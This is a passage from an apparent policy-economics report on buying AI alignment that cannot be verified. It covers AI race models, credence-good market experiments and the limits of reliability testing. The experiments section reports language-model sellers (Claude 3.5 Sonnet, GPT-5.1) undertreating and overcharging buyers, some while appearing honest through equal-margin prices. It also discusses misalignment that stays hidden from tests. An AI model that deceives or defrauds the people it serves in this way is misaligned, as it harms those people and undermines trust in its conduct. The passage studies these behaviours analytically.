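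If a package costs less than 45, the state buys it without a test. Evidence can still be useful, but it lowers spending. If a package costs 40 and 20 per cent of fakes pass the test, a state that buys only what passes will buy 55 packages in 100, and its average spending falls from 40 to 22. Its chance of disaster rises slightly, from 5.5 to about 6 per cent, because some of the packages it rejects are real. Evidence therefore raises this state's spending only if the package costs between 45 and 90.

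Those limits depend on the state's beliefs. If it thinks only 20 per cent of packages are real, an untested one is worth 18, so evidence could change its decision at any cost from 18 to 90. But the test has to be more accurate, and at a cost of 50 the highest acceptable false-pass rate falls from 72 to 18 per cent. A government that puts the loss from a disaster at 2,000 would consider real packages costing up to 180.

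A rival also affects how much safety is worth to a state. If the rival's system could cause the same disaster, the state's own package protects it only when the rival's system does not fail. With a 10 per cent chance of a disaster caused by the rival, a real package is worth 81 instead of 90. The state would then not buy a package that costs 85, whatever a test showed.

### Races in which everybody knows how safe they are

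The best-known model of an AI race leaves out this uncertainty about what is real. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

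If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

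They compare three situations, which differ in what the teams know about capability. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

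Risk falls when capability matters more than corner-cutting, because a team then gains little by dropping its precautions. It also falls when there is less enmity between teams, and usually when there are fewer teams. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team without this information has an even chance of winning, so cutting precautions would endanger a victory it may well get anyway. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut them, because doing so gives it the best chance of winning.

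Knowing rivals' capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a weak winner, and the winner is weak only if every team is. When they also know each other's, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. As capability comes to matter more, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance of a close race. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when capability matters enough and enmity between teams is high enough.

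This result is sometimes a reason to be wary of openness about AI, but the information in the model is only about capability. Each team knows exactly how safe its own AI is because it chose the level of safety. Suppose instead that precautions work only half the time and no team can tell when. Every payoff in the model then halves, so the teams take the same precautions as before, and their AI succeeds half as often. Doubt about whether safety is real does not discourage them because it also reduces the value of winning. In the alignment package example, by contrast, doubt reduces the value of the package but not what a state gives up to get it. A state that treats the loss from delay as fixed, whatever it thinks of its own system, will underinvest in safety in a way that the teams in the model do not.

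Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the same framework to states and add luck, so the state with the higher score probably wins but may not. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead matters. If two equally capable states take equal precautions, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one then lowers its safety by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, its chance rises to 55 per cent when decisiveness is 1 and to 88 per cent when decisiveness is 10.

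More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capability makes a race safer. In one modelled example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capability is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Openness can calm a race by showing a laggard that it is too far behind to bother competing, but it can also intensify a race by showing two states that they are nearly level.

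Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built its own missiles quickly rather than give up, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that proof of a real Soviet lead might have prevented the race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a public demonstration by a rival that turned out to be only slightly ahead, and it made the United States speed up. These cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they are weak evidence for it, but they do show that a state can respond strongly to claims about a rival that it cannot check.

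The atomic bomb project suggests that decisiveness rises over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast when it would have a weapon, and it put speed ahead of caution. If AI develops the same way, the best evidence about alignment may arrive late, when there is a nearly finished system to test and states are least willing to wait.

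In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner's precautions matter. When the loser's experiments can also cause disasters, states take fewer precautions because each gets less of the benefit of being careful. The researchers also expect a state that worries about disasters to be less careful against a less worried rival than against an equally worried one. But like Armstrong and colleagues, they assume that a state gets exactly the safety it chooses.

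### When a safer system leads to more risk

Evidence of alignment is meant to make a state willing to deploy a system, so it can increase the danger if the state would otherwise have waited. The closest formal treatment is *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe about risky technology in general.

Two states learn about a technology in three stages, and each can see which stage the other has reached. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the third stage can deploy without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

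In one example, losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster, one state is a stage ahead, and the weaker version of the technology has a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20 per cent, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up they use the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. With these numbers, cutting the powerful version's risk from 21 to 16 per cent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes take corners faster.

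The states in this model know the risk exactly. Alignment is hidden, however, so states might believe in an improvement that never happened. If both think the risk has fallen to 16 per cent when it is still 21 per cent, they deploy immediately and the chance of disaster is about 22 per cent. A test that passes fake improvements does the most harm when states have been delaying deployment.

The numbers depend on values that Stafford and colleagues chose for illustration in a preliminary paper, so they are weak evidence about actual AI risks. The paper is more useful for showing that risk compensation happens when states are not yet using the riskiest version. If enmity is high enough for them to use it regardless, making it safer reduces the danger. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a highly hostile laggard that is not far behind will cut corners to gamble for advantage, and if it catches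 up, the shared risk falls. A moderately hostile laggard, or an incapable one, holds back until it has caught up.

The alignment package shows the same thing from the buyer's side. In the original example, the state was going to use its AI system anyway, and a package that passed a test with a 20 per cent false-pass rate cut the chance of disaster from 10 to about 2.6 per cent. Now suppose that using the system is optional and brings a benefit of 90. Without the package, the expected loss of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the state does not deploy. An untested package reduces the expected loss to 55 but costs 50, so the state still does not deploy. With a package that has passed the test, the expected loss and the cost add up to about 76. The state therefore deploys and gains about 14, but the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 2.6 per cent.

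This is a good decision for the state but not necessarily for its neighbours, who would share in the disaster but not the benefit. The effect of proof on safety depends mainly on what a state would do without it. A state in a calm race can wait for proof, and may then deploy something it would otherwise have left alone. A state in a fierce race will deploy anyway, so proof would make everyone safer, but it is also the least willing to accept the delay.

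Stafford and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes better to share safety research only after the research has reduced the risk substantially. Researchers could also concentrate on making weaker versions safer, which gives states a reason to prefer them. This advice assumes that states would learn about partial progress accurately, but for alignment they might not.

### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

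A simpler model from the American research organisation RAND separates races that states could agree to slow down from races they could not. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either proceeds cautiously or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. Both benefit from AGI, but the one that gets it first benefits more. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss that represents catastrophic risk.

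Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 100 and getting it second is worth 20, and that a cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. The table gives a country's expected payoff at two levels of the shared cost.

| | Shared cost of 25 | Shared cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 51 | 66 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 19 | 34 |
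| Both accelerate | 35 | 50 |

When the shared cost is 25, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious does best by being cautious too. Neither wants to break an agreement, though each would accelerate if it expected the other to. When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here when the shared cost falls below 16, the expected gain from accelerating alone.

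Abraham and colleagues do not model alignment evidence, but it would change the shared cost in their model. Evidence that fast development is dangerous would raise that cost and make restraint possible, while evidence that alignment works even in a hurry would lower it. If reassuring evidence cut the cost from 25 to 10, two cautious states would start racing and each end up 10 worse off, despite the improvement in safety. Two states that were already racing would each gain 15. As in the paper on risk compensation, the result depends on whether the states were already holding back.

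In a version where the race lasts several rounds, countries also earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round and the shared cost is 10, cautious development has to earn 6 more per round than accelerated development to keep both countries cautious. If the chance is only 10 per cent, about 0.7 more is enough. Believing that AGI is imminent therefore makes restraint harder, even if nothing else has changed. Countries can also keep each other cautious by threatening to race if the other does, but Abraham and colleagues point out that this works only if each can detect the other's acceleration.

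The model assumes that both countries have the same correct information about costs and benefits, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. It also assumes that caution achieves nothing once the rival has accelerated, since both countries bear the full cost either way. A country would then ignore even perfect evidence about its own system. In reality, its caution would probably still reduce the risk.

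Some race models assume away any role for evidence about alignment. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This leaves out the possibility of disaster, so if alignment slows the growth of capability, states cut it to the lowest workable level. Such a state would gain nothing from a real alignment package, and no test could persuade it to buy one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes that the chance that AGI is aligned rises steadily with the time spent on safety research before deployment, from almost zero towards certainty. Every month of delay then adds some real safety, and the model has no fake packages. But a state that cannot check alignment does not know whether another month has achieved anything.

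### Does a state need proof in order to win?

Some people who want their own country to win the race still think it should spend much more on alignment. Their argument, which dates from 2023, is that a lack of proof that AI is safe will hold back deployment. As AI becomes more powerful, the press, company boards, employees and security officials will pay attention, much as governments went from ignoring covid to imposing lockdowns within weeks. The reaction may be clumsy, but even a clumsy one is likely to obstruct deployment. Present methods rely on people judging what a system does, which will stop working when its output is too complicated to judge. A country with a system that might be safe will then be unable to use it, while a country with a convincing solution can go ahead.

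If this is right, rivalry gives states a reason to pay for alignment. Suppose public resistance to a system that has not passed a test costs the state 30. A package that passes then brings an extra 30, and at a cost of 85 the highest false-pass rate the state would accept rises from about 5 per cent to 57 per cent. At that rate, nearly two in five of the packages that passed would be fake. The state gets the extra 30 whether or not its system is aligned, so public pressure would create demand for a convincing test, which may not be an accurate one.

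The argument is strongest for AI that a company sells across the economy, where customers, courts and legislators can all object. It is weaker for a classified military system that the public doesn't know exists. The officials who approve such a system may worry more about being late than about proof of safety, and the Pentagon has stated a preference for speed. People also may not demand proof before an accident, since many will take two years of good behavior as proof.

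Critics of racing argue instead that states misjudge their own interests. They say supporters of a race underestimate the risks, which include nuclear instability and safety research that cannot keep up, and overestimate the prize, because the winner may not be able to dominate the losers. They also think cooperation and carefully designed deterrence could bring most of the benefits at much less risk. If fear of the rival has doubled the apparent cost of delay from 17.5 to 35, the package really costs 67.5, not 85, and a test with a false-pass rate of up to 30 per cent would be good enough. On this view, states most need better evidence about the race.

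That evidence may be no easier to get, because nobody can observe what winning is worth until somebody has won. A government that misjudges the prize will still act on its estimate. In Abraham and colleagues' model, too, countries decide whether to race based on the costs and benefits they perceive.

People who expect lack of proof to delay deployment and people who worry that proof would speed up the race both think that convincing evidence of alignment would lead states to deploy sooner. In the 2023 argument, this is a reason to pay for alignment, because whoever has the evidence wins. The worry about speed is that states would deploy more systems, with more power, based on evidence that could be wrong. Both views assume that lack of proof is a real obstacle. If states will deploy without proof, having it gives them no competitive advantage and does not speed up the race.

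### Whose system, and who sees the evidence

Evidence about a rival's system has different effects from evidence about a state's own, and some of them are unwelcome. An aligned system does what its owner wants, so proof that a hostile state's AI is aligned also shows that it will serve that state reliably. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with an enmity of 1 does not care whether the rival's AI succeeds or causes a disaster. At lower levels of enmity, a state prefers its rival's AI to be safe, and evidence that it is safe removes one reason to rush. Stafford and colleagues find that a leader sometimes deploys early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. Proof that the laggard was being careful would weaken that motive.

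States in an agreement may only need to check whether each kept its promise, for instance to spend six months on testing before deployment. This is easier than checking whether a system is aligned. If states can check compliance, an agreement can stop them from undercutting each other even when neither can measure alignment. But if the promised testing does not work, both can keep their promises and still deploy unsafe systems.

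*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a trade in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement because both sides would lose by leaving it. An offer of safety methods alone would be less attractive to a laggard that could not tell whether they worked.

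It also matters who sees the evidence. Private evidence, such as an audit that only one government reads, is enough for that government to decide whether to buy a package. But it doesn't reassure a rival, who sees only that the system is now in use and may conclude that the government has stopped being careful. Public evidence could reassure the rival, but showing that a system behaves well on hard tasks also shows that it can do them, so proof of alignment would often reveal capability too. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result applies to the capability revealed. Revealing it may discourage a rival who is far behind and alarm one who is close.

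The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states keep their capabilities secret but publish their alignment methods, including training procedures and tests that anybody can run. It argues that publishing these methods makes everyone's systems safer without weakening a state's position in the race, because the methods do not help anyone train a more powerful model. It concedes that some methods, such as training on human ratings, improve both alignment and capabilities, and suggests leaving out the details that would help a rival build a stronger system.

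The claim that a leading state loses nothing by publishing its alignment methods conflicts with the argument that alignment is the key to winning. If a rival is holding back only because it cannot align its system, publishing a solution lets it deploy, and the leader loses its advantage. The leader loses little by publishing only if states would deploy regardless. In that case, publishing is likely to make the world safer, because the rival would deploy either way and would now have better methods.

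Publishing a test, unlike publishing a method, also lets any developer train a system to pass it, which raises the false-pass rate. A state could publish its methods and keep some tests secret, but then its rivals would have to take its word for the results. Neither published methods nor published tests would show a rival whether the state had used them on the classified system it was about to deploy. To find out, the rival would have to inspect the system or trust an inspector who had.

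## Experiments with buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Economists can test the theory of credence goods by paying people to act as mechanics and drivers. The experimenter knows what each buyer needs and can count every case of cheating, which no state can do with its AI suppliers. Students, people recruited online and language models have all played versions of this game.

### The game

The game assigns values and costs to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's garage model. A buyer gains 10 if his problem is solved. Half of the buyers need an expensive treatment that costs the seller 6, and the rest need only a cheap one that costs 2. After seeing the posted prices, a buyer either picks a seller or stays out of the market for a certain 1.6.

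Suppose four sellers compete for four buyers, and a seller without customers earns nothing. With no rules, a selfish seller gives every buyer the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. A buyer who expects this has an even chance of gaining 10, so he will pay at most 3 (prices are whole numbers). Competition pushes the price down to 3. Each buyer then earns 2 on average and each seller earns 1 per sale, so total market income is 12.

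Honest treatment would double that income to 24, because each of the four buyers would get a treatment that is worth 10 and costs 4 on average. In theory, either treatment verifiability or liability is enough to achieve this. With treatment verifiability, competition leads sellers to charge 3 for the cheaper treatment and 7 for the more expensive one, earning 1 on either. With liability, the price settles at 5. Buyers earn 5 on average in both cases.

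### What people did

In the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In the basic version, a computer randomly paired each buyer with one seller each round, and sellers received 1.6 if they made no sale. Theory predicts no trade in this version without rules, because a seller would earn only 1 at the highest price a wary buyer would accept.

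| | No rules | Treatment verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who bought | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Undertreatment of buyers who needed the expensive treatment | 53% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyer's average income per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Without rules, nearly half of the buyers still bought, though the lemons argument suggests the market should collapse. They earned less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out. If states behave like these students, they may keep buying AI whose quality they cannot judge and get less safety than they paid for.

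Making sellers liable roughly doubled spending per buyer, from about 3.2 to 6.4 a round. The average price paid rose from 7.08 with no rules to 7.77 with liability, and many more buyers made a purchase. Sellers also earned more. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that buyers pay too little because they cannot rely on quality.

Sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With no rules, 27 per cent gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and a similar share always gave the cheap treatment. But buyers could not tell the two kinds of seller apart and, on average, still lost money.

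Buyers learned from experience only when it was bad. After a treatment that worked, 57 per cent of buyers bought again in the next round, compared with 32 per cent after an undertreatment. Buyers who needed only the cheap treatment could not detect a dishonest seller, and they kept trusting sellers who would have cheated them on a serious problem. A state whose AI system has had only easy work is in the same position, because it has not seen how the system behaves on hard work.

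### Why watching the work did not help

Treatment verifiability had no measurable effect, though it should have worked as well as liability. For it to work, sellers had to post prices with equal margins, and they did so only about 4 per cent of the time. Around 95 per cent of the price pairs made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common pair was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which leaves margins of 4 and 2. These prices look fair because an honest seller would split the gains equally with the buyer, but they also let the seller earn twice as much by undertreating.

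Even when sellers posted prices that gave them the same profit on both treatments, about 40 per cent of buyers who needed only the cheap treatment received the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal shares. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment, while the buyer gains 6 from the cheap one and 2 from the expensive one. A seller who resents earning less than her customer can therefore provide the expensive treatment, so that both gain 2, without reducing her own profit.

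The main advantage of sponsoring an AI project over buying from a laboratory is closer observation, but closer observation had no value in the basic version of the game.

Reputation and competition, the usual remedies in ordinary markets, did little better. When buyers could recognise sellers they had met before, trade in markets without rules rose from 45 to 63 per cent, but undertreatment stayed at 56 per cent. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found large benefits from reputation in a game where every buyer needed the expensive treatment. Buyers in that game always discovered cheating, so sellers had reason to protect their reputations. The game was therefore closer to a market for an experience good than for a credence good, which roughly accounts for the different results.

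When buyers could choose among four sellers, prices fell by about 2 and trade without rules rose to 73 per cent, but undertreatment did not fall. The best result without liability came when all the other conditions were combined, so that buyers could see the treatment, compare sellers and remember them. Buyers and sellers then achieved 46 per cent of the possible gains, but sellers still undertreated 36 per cent of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment. A state that buys from several laboratories, inspects their records and keeps track of its suppliers would be in about this position.

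When sellers were liable, competition drove their income down to 1.23 a round, below the 1.6 they would have earned by making no sale, while buyers did very well. A laboratory that had to guarantee its work at such prices would do better to leave the market, so a state that insists on a guarantee should expect to pay more.

### Could a state have the rule that worked?

Liability in the laboratory was stronger than any law because the software removed the option of undertreating. Buyers did not have to notice a failure, prove it or collect damages, and trade unsurprisingly flourished. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets, because somebody has to establish whether the treatment worked, and the result often depends partly on what the customer did. They give the example of a patient's pain, which a court cannot measure.

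Contracts can bring a state fairly close to the rule that worked best in the experiment when failures are small, frequent and easy to prove. For rare or unwatched situations, the equivalent would be a guarantee that no misaligned system reaches the state. Enforcing that guarantee would take a reliable test of alignment, which the state lacks and which would mean it was no longer buying a credence good.

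### Fraud outside the laboratory

Evidence from real markets suggests that professionals cheat too, though students playing for a few euros might do so more readily. A field study of car repair by the economist Henry Schneider found all three kinds of fraud: garages did unnecessary work, neglected defects that needed urgent attention and billed for parts and labour they had not supplied. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the under- and overtreatment he found as widespread, and cites a 2013 field experiment on taxi rides by Balafoutas and three co-authors as evidence that fraud by experts is common and costly. A taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city is exposed to all three kinds, since the driver can take a roundabout route, rig the meter or end the ride in the wrong place.

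Estimates of overtreatment vary by market. A US Department of Transportation survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. In Switzerland, an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This difference may suggest overtreatment, but doctors' families may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

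Professionals also respond to profit margins, as the theory predicts. Caesarean births become more common when insurers pay more for them relative to normal births. Japanese doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe favour those with higher markups.

In a 2016 field experiment, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found that sellers behave less honestly when the customer is insured. An official who buys AI with public money resembles an insured customer, since he does not pay the bill himself and may have left office by the time a fault appears. In a later experiment on repairs, the same economists found that online ratings improved outcomes, but online help that let customers diagnose the fault themselves did not. Governments could copy the ratings by sharing records of how each supplier's systems had misbehaved, though these would cover only misbehaviour that somebody had noticed.

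Undertreatment can bring a seller more business. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a dishonest mechanic sells a cheap repair that he knows will fail, because the customer will probably come back to him for the expensive repair rather than pay to search for another mechanic. A state tied to one laboratory is exposed to the same trick, since each visible failure gives it a reason to buy more fixes from that laboratory. In the model, customers can also be worse off when more mechanics are honest, because customers then accept recommendations more readily and the remaining dishonest mechanics take advantage.

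### Choosing among AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment on a lemons market for AI itself. Participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. The researchers varied the number of lemons and what participants could see about the systems.

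A system's quality consisted of its accuracy score and the quality of its data, which represented how well it would cope with new cases. Some participants saw neither, some saw only the accuracy score, and a final group saw both, in a market where low-quality systems were common.

Participants who saw no information about the AI systems used AI too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common. They learned a little over the ten rounds. Showing the accuracy score did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The benefit shrank when lemons dominated the market.

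Participants with full information avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and earned around 20 per cent less than they would have by always delegating. Buyers may therefore respond too weakly even to perfect evidence. Better evidence might also affect which AI system a state buys more than how much it is willing to pay.

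The accuracy score is like a good test record, and the hidden data quality is like the system's behavior in situations nobody tested. Disclosing only the score still helped, which is encouraging for a state with imperfect tests. But it helped because the score was true and gave some information about overall quality. A test with a high false-pass rate would not have helped. Erlei and colleagues say that their measure of quality leaves out alignment with human values.

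### Publishing what the AI was told to want

The buyer's main problem in the credence-good game is that he doesn't know what the seller wants. A human seller cannot prove that she is generous, but if an AI system acts for her, she can publish its instructions. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested whether publishing them would help, using the one-shot version of the game and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic.

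He first ran the game with only human players. About two thirds of buyers bought both when there were no rules and under treatment verifiability, and about 80 per cent bought under liability. The players were adults recruited online in the United States, 14 years after the students played, and they responded to the rules as the students had. But they cheated less, with only 15 to 20 per cent of sellers overcharging.

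Erlei then paired human buyers with AI sellers he had instructed to earn as much as possible. Without rules, between 44 and 50 per cent of buyers bought, compared with 66 per cent when the sellers were human. Under liability, the gap disappeared. Buyers seem to care whether a seller is human or AI only when nothing else protects them.

One group of these AI sellers had received data on 300 earlier choices by human buyers. Under treatment verifiability, they set prices with equal margins, as an honest seller would, and buyers chose them as often as they chose human sellers. The AI sellers then undertreated these buyers, who could not tell from the prices in this game that this would happen.

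In the last experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model, and most did. Some could also choose the model's objective. The most popular choices were to maximise the seller's own income and to maximise the joint income of seller and buyer, and about a fifth chose fairness between the two. Only some buyers could see the chosen objective.

| Market with no other rules, sellers choosing the objective | Objective hidden | Objective published |
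|---|---|---|
| Buyers who bought | 66% | 80% |
| Buyers choosing an AI told to maximise the seller's income | 53% | 11% |
| Buyers choosing an AI told to maximise joint income | 20% | 58% |
| Income achieved, as a share of the maximum | 52% | 74% |

Publishing the objectives closed more than half the gap between the market's result with hidden objectives and the 84 per cent that human traders reached under liability. But sellers earned the most, 1.9 each, when every AI was selfish and buyers could not see it. They earned 1.5 each when they chose the objectives and buyers could see them. Sellers would therefore have a reason to keep objectives secret unless a rule forced them to publish.

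The experiment is the most hopeful evidence in this group, because its remedy doesn't require anyone to check a result. A state could demand that a laboratory publish the instructions and training aims behind its systems. But buyers in the experiment could believe what they read, because the experimenter displayed the actual instruction and no seller could lie. They also relied on the model to do as instructed. In Erlei's simulations with AI on both sides and verifiable treatments, a model told to care only about fairness still undertreated half of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment. A published objective shows what the laboratory wanted, which is useful against a dishonest laboratory, but the alignment problem is that training may have produced something else.

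### Markets run by AI agents

Replacing the human buyers with AI did not solve the problem. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, act as both buyers and sellers. They gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own income, fairness or joint income.

When the agents played once, every buyer entered the market under liability. Without rules, buyers stayed out unless the sellers' objective was joint income. They could not see that objective, but the very low prices attracted them. Under treatment verifiability, selfish sellers set equal margins, as the theory recommends, but attracted no buyers, while sellers with no stated objective set prices that rewarded undertreatment and attracted every buyer. The model's buyers responded to low prices and ignored the incentives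 that the margins gave sellers.

Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew in most buyers under every objective, but sellers kept cheating. The table compares these markets with the 2011 student markets in which sellers also competed and buyers could not recognise individual sellers. The comparison of gains is rough because students who sold nothing received 1.6.

| Sellers | Undertreatment, no rules | Undertreatment, treatment verifiability | Gains achieved, no rules | Gains achieved, treatment verifiability |
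|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 100% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own income | 100% | 97% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 0% | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, joint income | 6% | 3% | 87% | 95% |

Letting buyers see the treatment helped students in these competitive markets but hurt most of the AI traders. Reputation also had mixed effects, raising total income when sellers had no stated objective and lowering it when they were selfish. In the selfish market with reputation, buyers as a group earned 55 over the 16 rounds but could have earned 102 by staying out. Erlei and Meub did not test liability over repeated rounds.

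The objectives the sellers were given mattered far more than any rule except liability. This suggests that a state would gain more from knowing an AI system's real objective than from watching its work, although the objective is harder to observe. The results are weaker evidence of how GPT-5.1 treats real customers. Its instructions were to act as a participant, stay in character and find a strategy, and they called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", so cheating may have been good play rather than a sign of bad aims. The experiments cover only two models, and later ones may play differently.

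The AI buyers' mistakes could matter in practice, because a ministry might ask an AI system to compare bids from laboratories. A system that judged the bids mainly by price would favour whichever laboratory had saved money on safety.

### From small games to rare disasters

Buyers in all the credence-good games learned whether their problem was solved, usually within minutes. In the 2011 experiment without rules, a typical buyer made about seven purchases in 16 rounds and discovered an undertreatment about twice, in a session that lasted an hour and a half. If a state's AI system had a hidden flaw, and each year brought a 1 per cent chance of a situation that would expose it, the state would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of discovering the flaw within ten years. The student buyers had far more feedback and still lost money, so the games probably understate how long a state could go on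 buying unsafe systems.

The students' losses were also small and recoverable. They earned 14 euros on average, and a bad round cost them a euro or two. A government facing a possible catastrophe has more reason to be careful, and it can hire specialists and take months over a decision. It is harder to say how higher stakes would affect sellers. The threat of disaster might make engineers more scrupulous than the students were, but a contract worth billions would make cheating more tempting.

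The games give buyers knowledge that no state has. Every participant knew what each treatment cost and that half of the buyers needed the expensive one. A state doesn't know how likely it is that routine safety training will be enough, and experts disagree about it. Sellers in the games also diagnosed every problem perfectly, whereas a laboratory may be mistaken about its own system. The exact rates of cheating are therefore a poor guide to AI procurement. The finding that treatment verifiability does little is a better guide, because the result was much the same with students, online participants and two language models, and state buyers would find it harder than any of them to judge what they need.

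The 1.6 that buyers received for staying out may matter most of all for states. A state that fears a rival may expect to be much worse off without advanced AI. Suppose staying out costs the buyer 3 instead of paying 1.6. With no rules and a selfish seller, the buyer still has only an even chance of gaining 10, but will now pay up to 8 for it. In the original game, a buyer would pay at most 8 for a treatment certain to work. A frightened state could therefore pay the price of a guaranteed system for one with an even chance of failing.

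## Tests on AI systems: telling alignment from apparent obedience

If a state could test an AI system before buying it, it could avoid paying the price of a guaranteed system for an unreliable one. The simplest test is to run the system many times and count its failures, but even a test with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than most buyers would expect.

### What a clean record can show

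If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials with no failures, an observer can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

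A state could run that many trials of an AI system. At ten minutes each, they would take one copy 57 years, but 10,000 copies working at once would finish in about two days. It is harder to ensure that the trials are good evidence of alignment.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how far testing falls short of establishing the reliability required of programs that control aircraft and industrial plants. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. The most quoted requirement for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failure, a tester would first have to watch it do so, which would take about 114,000 years.

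Strong assurance therefore has to come mostly from good reasons for confidence that the observer had before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, somebody who needs a program to run for about a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, must already believe that it will run that long. Engineers in other fields can often justify such beliefs by testing under extra strain. If a bridge survives a heavier load than it will ever carry in use, it will survive the lighter ones. Software, including neural networks, fails on particular combinations of events, so there is no single strain to increase.

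A laboratory's good record is limited evidence that its next system will be aligned. If a method has produced five good products out of five, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the sixth is good at six sevenths, or 86 per cent. For alignment that estimate is too high, because nobody has confirmed that the first five systems were aligned.

The 3/*n* limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to calculate one user's reliability from the other's. Three million variations on one invented border crisis may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The limit assumes an unchanged system too. A repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so the repaired version needs another long test run before anyone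 can be confident in it. A state whose supplier updates its model every few months has to restart testing after each update.

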